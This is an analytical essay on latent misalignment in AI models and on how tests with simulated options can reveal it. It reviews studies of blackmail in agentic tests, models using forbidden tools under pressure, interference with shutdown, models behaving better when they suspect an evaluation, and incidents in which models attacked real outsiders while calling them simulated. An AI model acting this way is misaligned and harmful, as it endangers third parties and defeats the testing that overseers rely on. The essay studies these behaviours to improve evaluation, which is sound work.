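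The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on near-copies of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included near-copies, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. A low rate of misbehavior on a test can therefore be misleading if the developers trained the model on something close to that test.

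The content of the advice mattered. In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. Kutasov and colleagues believe the training works because it teaches the reasons for good behavior along with the behavior. If so, the model's behavior in the tests is at least partly reasoned. But the experiment shows only that explanations in the training data change what the model later does, not that the model goes through the same reasoning when it acts. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

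Researchers think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model may fall back on what it learned from ordinary text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. They think this happened when Anthropic's Claude 4 models were given tools in dramatic situations, because nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of conversations without tools. One test supports this hypothesis: the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though few of these texts had much in common with the test.

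On this hypothesis, what the email agent does with its new tool depends on whether the model treats the situation as covered by its safety training. Small changes to the training can affect that. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations where the tools were of no use, and the model then improved faster on the tests with tools. The descriptions may have taught the model that the same standards apply when tools are present, since they didn't teach it what to do with a tool.

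Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed how the model should behave, and then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents came before. The examples alone left the values underdetermined, but the difference came from documents the researchers had chosen, so it could in principle be predicted and was not an accident of the random seed.

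Anthropic's own researchers don't think they have solved the problem. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A developer therefore can't assume that good behavior with old options will extend to a new one. This is compatible with the results on advice, which show only that training can carry over to very different situations. Lindsey says the team is doing its current work partly because it needs to predict how training will shape a model's alignment, which suggests that such predictions are still unreliable.

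## Wants that form only when the option appears

The CoinRun agents had finished training before anyone moved the coin, so whatever made them run past it was already in their weights. After a language agent learns of a new option, it can reason about it, write notes that it will read the next day, or go through more training before using it. By the time it acts, it may want something that it didn't want when the option appeared.

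Lewis remarks in *Finkish Dispositions* that annoyances can make a man irascible and that peace and quiet can soothe him again. A calm man who would turn irascible after a month next to a building site isn't irascible now, only disposed to become so. Yli-Vakkuri (2010), in *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions*, describes a vase that isn't fragile but, like Martin's dead wire, would change just in time, becoming fragile right before anyone struck it.

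### The conditional fallacy

In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope gave the name "conditional fallacy" to a mistake that ignores such changes. It starts from a definition of this form:

x is in state F now exactly when x would do G if C happened.

The definition fails if C would change whether x is in state F. For example, a woman reading alone believes that nobody is talking to her. If somebody asked her whether anyone was talking to her, she would say yes. Defining her beliefs by the answers she would give gets this belief wrong, because the question would change it. The theory that people ought to believe whatever an ideally rational version of themselves would believe has a similar problem, because the ideal version would believe "I am ideal" and the real person shouldn't.

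Definitions of wanting can fail in the same way. Suppose we say that a clerk wants to steal from a safe exactly when the clerk would steal if given the key. A clerk who has never thought of stealing might start wanting to after carrying the key for a week, and the definition would then imply that the clerk had wanted to all along. Stalnaker's definition of desire has this problem too if learning about an option changes what a system desires.

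The mouse is the easy case because it picks each move in a single calculation. Its current weights determine whether it would go through the hatch immediately.

The email agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, and each sentence becomes part of its input. In an invented case, it learns that it can send email and finds the file about the faulty brakes. In half of its runs it begins by writing that drivers are in danger, and it then contacts the newspaper 90 percent of the time. In the other half it begins by writing that this is a matter for the office's lawyers, and it then contacts the newspaper 2 percent of the time. The overall chance is

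0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46.

Before the agent reads the file, its weights already fix the 46 percent chance that it will write to the newspaper. After one sentence of reasoning, the chance is either 90 percent or 2 percent, depending on what that sentence says. It seems more accurate to say that the agent is disposed to acquire one of two attitudes than that it already has either. If it wrote to the newspaper about 90 percent of the time however its reasoning began, we could more naturally say that it was disposed to write from the start.

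Memory can prolong the effect of a chance beginning. If the agent saves the note "I tell the public about dangerous products" after its first letter and reads it every morning, the letter's opening sentence could affect what the agent does for months.

If training continues, the result also depends on what the developer rewards. Two developers could connect the tool to identical agents, and one agent could learn to report wrongdoing to the press while the other learned to keep it confidential. The agent's present weights don't determine which it would become. An office deciding whether to connect the tool should worry about both the wants the agent already has and those it might form afterward, because either could lead it to write to a newspaper.

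### Concepts that stop short of the new case

A goal can also fail to cover a new option because it depends on a concept that doesn't cover that option. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" for this feature of concepts. He imagined someone who says there is a cat next door and has checked by looking at it, touching it and getting it to purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It could be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and the ordinary use of "cat" doesn't determine which.

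In *Open Texture*, Margalit states the general claim that no set of rules can determine how to apply a term with open texture in every possible situation, because nobody can foresee them all. Unlike an ordinary vague word such as "heap", which already has borderline cases, a word with open texture may have none until something unexpected happens.

In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. Whether the giant creature is a cat is underdetermined if people merely can't be certain, but if the meaning of "cat" doesn't extend that far, the answer is indeterminate until people decide how to use the word.

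Suppose the email agent's goal is to send only letters that the employee approves. In training, approval always meant that the employee had read a draft and accepted it. Now the employee sets up a second program to approve letters in the employee's name, and goes on holiday. Nobody has ever had to decide whether the program's acceptance counts as the employee's approval. The agent's weights will still produce a response, but the existing meaning of "approve" may not determine whether that response is right or wrong.

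In a thought experiment about AI, a system sets out to make as much water as possible. It then learns that water can be light, with ordinary hydrogen, or heavy, with a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium. The system might come into conflict with itself, with one part making heavy water and another undoing that work. It might think about its values and conclude that heavy water is the kind it likes. Or it might decide to put 90 percent of its resources into heavy water and 10 percent into light water.

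If it chooses heavy water, it may have discovered what its goal was about, or it may have adopted a new goal. An observer may be unable to tell which. Suppose one AI is 90 percent sure that the "water" in its goal means heavy water, and cares only about the right kind. It gives h liters of heavy water and l liters of light water an expected value of

0.9h + 0.1l.

A second AI is certain of its goal and values heavy water at 0.9 per liter and light water at 0.1. The two AIs would make the same choice between any two amounts. They differ only when there is something to learn. The first AI would give up some water to find out which kind its goal meant, and might put off irreversible steps until it knew, while the second would have no reason to do either.

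An AI can look for an answer even when there isn't one. Teaching several copies of the AI about hydrogen in different orders would be more informative. If nearly all of them chose heavy water, something in the original system already favored it. If each copy chose whichever kind of water it read about first, the order of the lessons would have produced the new goal.

Peter de Blanc proposed a way to handle such changes in 2011. The AI compares its old model of the world with its new one and looks for the correspondence that makes the two behave as similarly as possible. Each state in the new model then gets the average value of the old states it corresponds to. For example, suppose the AI valued a liter of water at 10 and a liter of any other liquid at 0. Light water behaves just as the old model expected water to behave, so it keeps the value of 10. Heavy water harms many living things in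 large amounts, so perhaps it corresponds 60 percent to "water" and 40 percent to "other liquid". Its value is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

If the AI already contains this procedure, its response to heavy water is determinate before it learns any chemistry. But a different measure of similarity would give a different number, and the original goal of making water gives no reason to prefer one measure over another.

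### Prices that people make up when asked

People also seem to form some preferences only when someone asks about them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, played 132 people at MIT a 30-second, high-pitched scream through headphones. They asked one group whether they would listen again for 10 cents, a second group whether they would for 50 cents, and a third group nothing. Everyone then named, nine times, the lowest payment they would accept to hear the scream for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Each time, the computer drew a price at random. Anyone who had asked for less heard the scream and was paid the computer's price, so answering truthfully was the best strategy.

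The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, the 50-cent group for 60 cents, and the third group for 44 cents. People consistently asked for more for longer screams, about 28 cents for the shortest, 49 for the middle one and 66 for the longest. The gap between the groups didn't close over the nine rounds, even though people kept hearing the sound.

In another experiment, 90 students heard the scream for up to ten minutes, and the first price came from the digits of their social security numbers. Those with low numbers then asked for $3.55 on average, and those with high numbers asked for $5.76. But when the students ranked the scream among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, their social security numbers made no detectable difference. They may already have had a settled dislike of the sound but no price for it.

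The first amount people considered affected their asking prices more than later amounts did. Ariely and colleagues asked 44 students about payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for listening to unpleasant sounds, in rising or falling order, with a different sound each time. By the third sound, everyone had considered the same three amounts, but those who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who started at 90 asked for 63. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices, pick a price from it for almost any reason, and then stay consistent with that price. Their answers look as if they come from a stable preference, but may only show that people remember what they said before.

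Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first scream experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The 50-cent group asked for about 25 cents and the 10-cent group for about 20. That 29 percent gap is roughly half the original and could easily be due to chance. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new experiment was too imprecise to count as a failure. Nearly half of its answers were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low number to pull them down. The results were compatible with no effect or with one larger than the original.

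Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) found, in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, that a first number influenced what people would pay for ordinary products under a variety of procedures. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results on all kinds of judgment and finds a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the number is random. When 316 people in Amsterdam rolled a die to get a first price for a bottle of wine, those with high rolls asked for only about 5 percent more than those with low rolls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may respond to a first number mainly when they take it as a hint about what something is worth.

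Even so, people who had already settled on a price for a sound they had just heard would have little use for a hint. The scream experiments therefore give some evidence that many people had no exact price until someone asked. Their answers were still partly predictable, because an experimenter who knew which question each group had heard could predict which group would ask for more.

A language agent's record could be misleading in the same way. If the email agent writes to newspapers about every fault it finds for a month, it may be acting on a want it had from the start, or it may be following the example of its first letter, which is still in its memory. To test this, the office could restart several copies from just before that letter, changing something trivial in each, such as the order of the files. If some copies then wrote to newspapers all month and others never did, the agent probably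 had no settled attitude to the press before the first letter.

### Ice cream and sweeteners

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who want to stop the development of superhuman AI, use human tastes to argue that an AI's wants will be hard to predict. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that natural selection favored ancestors who got enough energy from their food, and that this left people with a taste for sugar and fat. Once people could make new foods, they made ice cream and sweeteners that provide almost no energy, such as sucralose. An observer who knew only what natural selection had favored would have struggled to foresee either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave AIs with strange drives that happened to earn rewards, and expect those drives to lead to disaster once an AI is powerful enough to create new options for itself.

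The human taste for ice cream and sucralose is good evidence that such wants are hard to predict, but it doesn't show that they are indeterminate. Someone living 50,000 years ago would probably have liked ice cream at first taste. Sucralose tastes sweet because it acts on the same receptors as sugar, and people had those receptors long before anyone made sucralose. A biologist who could study the receptors might have predicted the result without knowing anything about the future of food. Coffee is different because many people dislike it at first and come to enjoy it only after drinking it for a while. An AI's response to a new option could be like either. To predict a want of the second kind, a researcher would need to know what the AI would experience as well as its weights.

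Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that training differs from natural selection because a language model learns from human text what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before developers train it to be honest and helpful. Natural selection favored inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well people pass on their genes through their own and their relatives' children. It couldn't have given early humans the goal of increasing this fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, but he thinks that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape what the system wants.

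He also thinks that anyone who learns from AI systems' strange failures should learn from their successes too, including the many times good behavior has carried over to new situations. The misbehavior he had seen mostly served recognizable ends, such as finishing a task or being helpful, whereas the argument from ice cream would lead us to expect stranger ones.

If Carlsmith is right, people can predict more about how an AI will respond to a new option than an observer of early humans could have predicted about how they would respond to dessert. But an AI that learns a concept from people also learns its gaps. An agent that understands "approval" exactly as its employee does will have no ready answer about whether approval counts when it comes from the program that approves letters during the holiday.

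Carlsmith finds it plausible that the motives of present systems would look quite alien to anyone who understood them, which he thinks would make it harder to predict how they apply in a particular case. He hopes that safety requires less than a full match with human wants. Image-recognition programs make mistakes that no person would make, yet they are often reliable enough to use on new pictures. Similarly, an AI with strange motives could be safe if it refused every dangerous option it actually met. But he calls it "extremely dangerous" to depend on such refusals from systems smarter than people.

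## What tests with simulated options can show

A developer who wants to know in advance whether a system would refuse a dangerous option can pretend to offer it. This is a simulated option, one that appears available though taking it has no real effect. For example, the office could give a copy of the email agent a tool that accepts letters and deletes them, put the file about the faulty brakes in its folder, and run it 100 times. Suppose the agent writes to a newspaper in 30 of those runs. To conclude that it would do so about as often with a working tool, the office has to assume three things:

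1. *Realism.* The agent responds to the simulated tool as it would to a real one.
2. *Resemblance.* The test cases are like the cases the agent would meet in use, in every respect that affects what it does.
3. *Stability.* The response comes from something lasting in the agent, and would survive small changes to the scenario.

A test of a language model can be exactly realistic. If an input in the test matches an input in use token for token, the same weights give the same probabilities, so a model that treats the input as a test will do so in both cases. But nobody has a record of what the agent would read in an office where it can send mail, because no such office exists yet. Testers have to invent the scenario, and signs that it is invented may affect the model's response.

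### Adding pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests what models would do with dangerous abilities they may not have, using 5,874 scenarios and 6,648 simulated tools. The scenarios cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves or gather resources. In each one, the model has a task and two tools for completing it. The instructions forbid one of the tools and describe the harm it would do. The other tool is safe but always fails, with an error message indicating a fault in the underlying software rather than a mistake by the model.

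The model then receives up to twelve increasingly urgent messages about, for example, a deadline, the company's finances or its own replacement. It gets up to twelve turns after each message, and the run ends if it uses the harmful tool. The table shows how often eight of the twelve models used that tool, and the average pressure level, from 0 to 12, at which they did.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless tool name | Average level when it gave in |
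|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% | 1.8 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% | 5.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% | 1.1 |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% | 2.5 |

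Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look the same when tested without pressure, so a developer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to prefer either model. Under pressure, one used the harmful tool in about an eighth of the scenarios and the other in more than three quarters. Models also differed in how their rates of harmful tool use rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly reached its highest rate by the fourth message, while GPT-4o's rate climbed steadily.

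The score counts a scenario if the model gives in at any point, so it would go up with the number of messages even if their content had no effect. A model with a constant 5 percent chance of using the harmful tool in each of the 13 rounds (one before the first message and one after each) would use it in

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49 percent

of scenarios. Sehwag and colleagues found that over 90 percent of GPT-4o's misuse came immediately after a message, which suggests that the messages matter. But every round after the first begins with a message, so a model that makes up its mind early in each round would show the same pattern. Replacing the urgent messages with neutral reminders would show how much of the rise comes from pressure.

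o4-mini used the harmful tool almost four times as often when it had a harmless-sounding name, although the tool did the same thing and the instructions contained the same warning. This counts against stability, because much of what looked like a refusal to do harm depended on a word in the tool's name.

The scenarios' resemblance to real situations is also doubtful. The safe tool never works, and a model that gives up receives the next message. GPT-4o gave up in about half of its rounds. In a real office, giving up might end the task, or somebody might repair the tool. The full-pressure rates therefore measure only how often a model will break a rule when it can't finish the job any other way and nobody accepts a refusal.

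### Measuring changes instead of rates

Even an accurate measure of how often a model does something doesn't explain why it does it. Suppose a model interferes with its own shutdown in 10 percent of runs. It may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the testers may have found a wording that could make a model do almost anything. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) of UK AISI argue that removing the threat of shutdown while keeping the rest of the scenario would help distinguish these explanations.

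Comparisons between models are also ambiguous. If one model interferes with shutdown less than another, it may care less about its survival, or it may be more reluctant to disturb any procedure people have set up. The two explanations predict different behavior when something other than a shutdown threatens the model. For an untried option, knowing which explanation is right matters more than knowing the rate of interference, because the underlying tendency may carry over to the new option even though the rate from an old scenario won't.

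Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of 11 test environments and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. In one environment, an employee asks an assistant to draft and send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. In another, an assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive, and one of them recommends discontinuing the assistant. Not sending the email and hiding the message both count as unsanctioned behavior.

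They call six of the features strategic, because these affect whether misbehaving would make sense for a system with a goal. Examples are whether the instructions give the model a goal, whether that goal conflicts with what people want, and whether misbehaving would work. The other six include instructions to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date. Their statistical model is

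odds of unsanctioned behavior = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂),

where b is a baseline for that model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature. An effect of log 2, about 0.69, doubles the odds. That takes a rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, or a rate of 33 percent to 50 percent.

To compare the two groups of features, they measured how much better the statistical model fit the data with the strategic features alone (S), the other features alone (N), and all twelve (T). The strategic share is

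(S − N + T) / 2T.

If the improvements were 60, 50 and 100, the share would be 110/200, or 55 percent. The actual share was slightly over half, and between 30 and 70 percent for most models. Järviniemi and colleagues find this hard to interpret. The share depends on which twelve features the researchers chose and how much they varied each, so it can't show that models are "half strategic" in general.

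The effects of single features are more informative. Giving the model a goal or creating a conflict over goals increased unsanctioned behavior in 92 percent of the cases where it had a clear effect. That consistency across models and environments is evidence of stability. But the behavior can still have an innocent explanation. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email about the chips when there was no conflict, and when there was one, they often asked the employee to clarify the request first.

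Whether misbehaving would achieve anything made little difference to what the models did. Järviniemi and colleagues count this as some evidence that the models responded more to prominent parts of the story than to the consequences of their actions. The evidence is weak, because the scenarios often included paragraphs about a threat or conflict but subtler cues about whether the action would work. If the result holds up, though, such models resemble an email agent that keeps writing to a newspaper after learning that it has closed, and their apparent goals would be a poor guide to how they use new tools.

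### Tuning a scenario until something happens

In the first versions of these environments, the models typically didn't misbehave, so the researchers changed the scenarios until the models did. Järviniemi and colleagues think this practice is common in the field and warn that it can produce false explanations.

Suppose testers write 100 versions of a scenario in which the office threatens to replace the email agent. In every version the agent has a 5 percent chance of misbehaving, and the threat has no effect on it. The testers run each version 20 times and keep the one with the most misbehavior. The probability that at least one version will show 4 or more cases in 20 by chance alone is about 80 percent. The testers then remove the threat from that version, run it again, and get about 1 case in 20. It looks as if the threat had made misbehavior four times as likely.

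More runs would eliminate this kind of luck, but not the effects of tuning the wording. If testers adjust every sentence of a scenario with the threat in place, the final wording may produce misbehavior only as a whole, so removing any sentence, even one about the weather, might reduce it. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by checking each change on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. They think this protects their comparisons between features, but they still arrived at their environments by searching for misbehavior, so the rates of misbehavior they measured may not apply to ordinary use.

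A tuned scenario does show that at least one input produces the behavior, but not what the system would do in a typical office.

### When a model suspects a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure alone doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested, or that it would have acted differently if it hadn't considered the possibility.

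Other evidence suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behavior. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the testing organization Apollo Research, described experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior and adding that awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a test that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the line might also have worked as a reminder not to cheat.

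In 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal states indicated that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

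The effect on a test result can be large. Suppose the email agent writes to a newspaper in 0.5 percent of cases when it suspects a test and in 20 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs and in 10 percent of cases in use, the overall rates are

in the test: 0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.3%;
in use: 0.10 × 0.5% + 0.90 × 20% ≈ 18%.

Testers could look only at the runs in which the model suspected nothing, but there would be about 40 of those in 1,000. With letters in 8 of those 40 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 32 percent. The testers would also have to identify those runs, and they can't assume that a model suspects nothing because it doesn't mention suspicion. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

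Suspecting that a scenario is a test can also make a model behave worse. The model has a reason to be careful if it thinks somebody is judging it, but if it thinks the people in the scenario are imaginary, it may see no harm in attacking them, or it may treat a dramatic scenario as a story and play its part. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think it's unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character is really trying to deceive anyone. They add that some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so an apparent lie may be an honest answer.

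An agent's suspicion that it is being tested may mask a disposition to misbehave, as packing protects a fragile glass, or it may show a different disposition. Which it does depends on what we take the trigger to be. If the trigger is a troubling file and an email tool, suspicion is a mask. If the trigger also includes believing that the situation is real, a test the agent sees through never supplies the full trigger, and the agent's good behavior is no evidence about that disposition either way. The agent might also become careful whenever a situation seems strange. It would then be careful with a real option that looked like a test, so the test would have shown a disposition that matters in use. Varying the agent's suspicion while keeping the option the same, as peralice did, can show how much the suspicion matters, but not why.

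### Real options that looked simulated

Sometimes an option labeled as simulated is real, and using it can do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

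In a separate incident, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious run, it tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise and described them as simulated.

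*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation with simulated tools to test whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought no real person was involved. The researchers added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that its main target was a real person outside the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 pieces, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

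These results suggest that the attack didn't depend on believing the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching for conclusions that would let it finish the task. For instance, it often inferred that the target was an AI because the person's files included instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. If they are right, a model's remark that a scenario is fake isn't enough reason to dismiss what it does there. The replays were simulations, although the original attack was not.

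The same researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The 60 percent isn't comparable with the 9 runs in 43, because the simulated exercises began with notes about earlier failures and the two counts cover different acts. The simulation reproduced the kind of behavior that had occurred with real options, but its results don't establish how often that behavior would occur with them.

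The two models that scored zero also gave different reasons for holding back in their written reasoning. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. If those reasons are genuine, an easier opportunity might change what GPT-5.5 does. Opus 5.5's zero is hard to interpret for another reason, which is that recent Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI over whether better training or recognition of tests explains the newer models' behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment.

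### Asking the model

Asking a system what it would do would take much less work. When Sehwag and colleagues asked their models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models answered "no" more than 99 percent of the time, then used them at the rates in the table. Mythos 5's answers about its target also conflicted with its actions. But in both cases the question was about what is permitted or harmful. A model can answer that correctly and still break the rule, as people do, without having made a false prediction about itself.

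*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compares what models choose with what they say they like. Tagliabue and Dung asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let each one explore four virtual rooms containing letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, or criticism of the model. In some sessions the favorite room cost the most coins to enter, and in others the room with the criticism paid the most.

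Stated preferences and choices generally matched, though more closely for some models and conditions than for others. Answers also depended on how the question was worded. When Tagliabue and Dung invited Claude Opus 4 to talk about anything it wanted, the most common theme in its answers was "liminal", a word for in-between places, but when they asked what it would *most* like to talk about, the most common theme was consciousness.

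Realism is less of a problem here than in a test of hacking. The rooms and coins were imaginary, but a model that chose a letter about consciousness did get to answer one. A simulation can supply the actual result of an option when that result is text, but not when the option is writing to a newspaper, because the effects that make such a letter matter come after the agent has finished writing.

Some options are safe enough to actually grant. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a tool for ending abusive conversations, which Tagliabue and Dung mention as part of the company's research on model welfare. If a model misuses this tool, the user loses only a conversation. Comparing how a model uses the tool in staged and real conversations would directly test how realistic the staged ones are. Researchers would have to match the conversations by what the users wrote, since a model might end fewer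 real conversations only because fewer real users are abusive.

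## What latent misalignment can mean

Suppose the office runs every test it can think of and the email agent never writes to a newspaper. An employee still calls the agent latently misaligned, because it would act against its developers' intentions if it had options it now lacks. The employee could mean any of four things:

- *Opposed goal:* the agent already has a goal that conflicts with its developers' intentions. This is true if something in its weights or saved notes does the work of such a goal.
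- *Disposition:* the agent would take the option in a suitable share of some stated range of cases. Its weights and sampling rule make this true or false, whether or not they contain anything like a goal.
- *Prediction:* the agent will take the option when it gets it. Later events make this true or false, so it is hardly a claim about anything latent.
- *Liability:* the agent isn't misaligned yet, but would become so once it had the option. This is true if what it would then read, write or learn would change it in that way.

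### Four mice and four agents

Each row of this invented table describes two systems that fit one of the claims. All the mice fetch the cheese in closed cages, and all the agents draft letters that the employee approves.

| Claim | Mouse | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed goal | Plans its moves and values being outside far above cheese, but treats the 4 that marks a hatch as a wall | Has a saved note that the public must hear about dangerous products, but doesn't know its new tool can send mail |
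| Disposition | Follows the outer wall out of habit, and so goes out through 80 percent of hatches | Imitates stories about honest employees, and so writes to a newspaper about 80 percent of troubling files |
| Prediction | Leaves only by hatches in the top wall, which is where its owner will put one | Writes to newspapers only about faulty brakes, and a car maker is about to become a client |
| Liability | Ignores hatches until it stumbles through one, finds cheese outside and gets more training | Leaves notes for the employee until three go unanswered, then concludes that only the press will listen |

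The planner has an opposed goal but stays in any cage whose hatch appears as a 4. The wall-follower usually leaves, but it would go through a hatch just as often if it led into another closed cage, so getting out isn't its goal. The planner's owner should make sure that a hatch never looks like ordinary floor, while the wall-follower's owner should fit a lock.

Liability and disposition are harder to separate when the weights stay fixed. The agent that gives up on the employee could also be described as having been disposed all along to write to the press after three unanswered notes. The difference is clearer when the system is trained further, because its present weights then no longer determine what it does. Carlsmith lists reasons why a system that wasn't deceiving anyone might still misbehave when it first gets a dangerous option. One is that a better chance of success might tempt it,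 much as power corrupts people, which would be a liability. Another is that new options might reveal that its refusals had always been shallow, which would be a disposition.

A disposition can also be broad enough to support predictions about new options. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on data written in a particular character changed their behavior consistently across diverse contexts and left their general abilities intact. The paper explains emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad misbehavior, as the model acquiring such a character. If that is right, people who know a model's character can predict something about how it will respond to a new option without finding a goal inside it.

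The developers' intentions can be unsettled too. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith asks whether a robot's designers intended it to react to an asteroid impact as it did. If they never thought about asteroids, there may be no answer. The people who trained the mouse may likewise never have thought about hatches. Carlsmith suggests asking whether the designers *would* object to the behavior, but that adds a counterfactual about what people would think to the one about what the network would do.

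### If there is no fact about the goal

Realists and reductionists about goals disagree about what could settle whether the mouse wants to be outside. If no fact settles it, the claim that the mouse has an opposed goal fails. The claim about its disposition and the prediction still hold, because the weights still send the mouse through some hatches and not others. The liability claim also holds if it means that the mouse would start leaving, rather than that it would start wanting to leave.

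Carlsmith's definitions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* allow for this. He calls behavior misaligned if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives rather than a lack of competence. He admits that he has no rigorous way to distinguish the two, and says that people could, if necessary, drop the term "alignment" and talk only about unintended or catastrophic behavior.

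If there is no fact about what the mouse wants with respect to hatches, it is neither secretly misaligned nor fully aligned. Its developer could still truthfully say that it has no goal of escaping, but precautions against escape could still be needed, just as people build levees against rivers that have no goal of flooding a town.

A claim that a system is or isn't disposed to misbehave has to specify a range of inputs. Carlsmith calls a system "fully aligned" if it wouldn't misbehave on any physically possible input. He counts only inputs that arrive through the channels its designers intended, and excludes direct changes to the weights, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal. But a language model that samples its words gives almost any output some tiny probability. If the mere possibility of one bad output counts as misbehavior, nearly every such model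 misbehaves on some input and so isn't fully aligned.

Describing a model's dispositions over narrower ranges of inputs is more informative. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. Such a model is disposed to behave well on inputs without the trigger and badly on inputs with it. The question of which of the two is the *real* model is about something other than its dispositions.

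### Dangerous inputs

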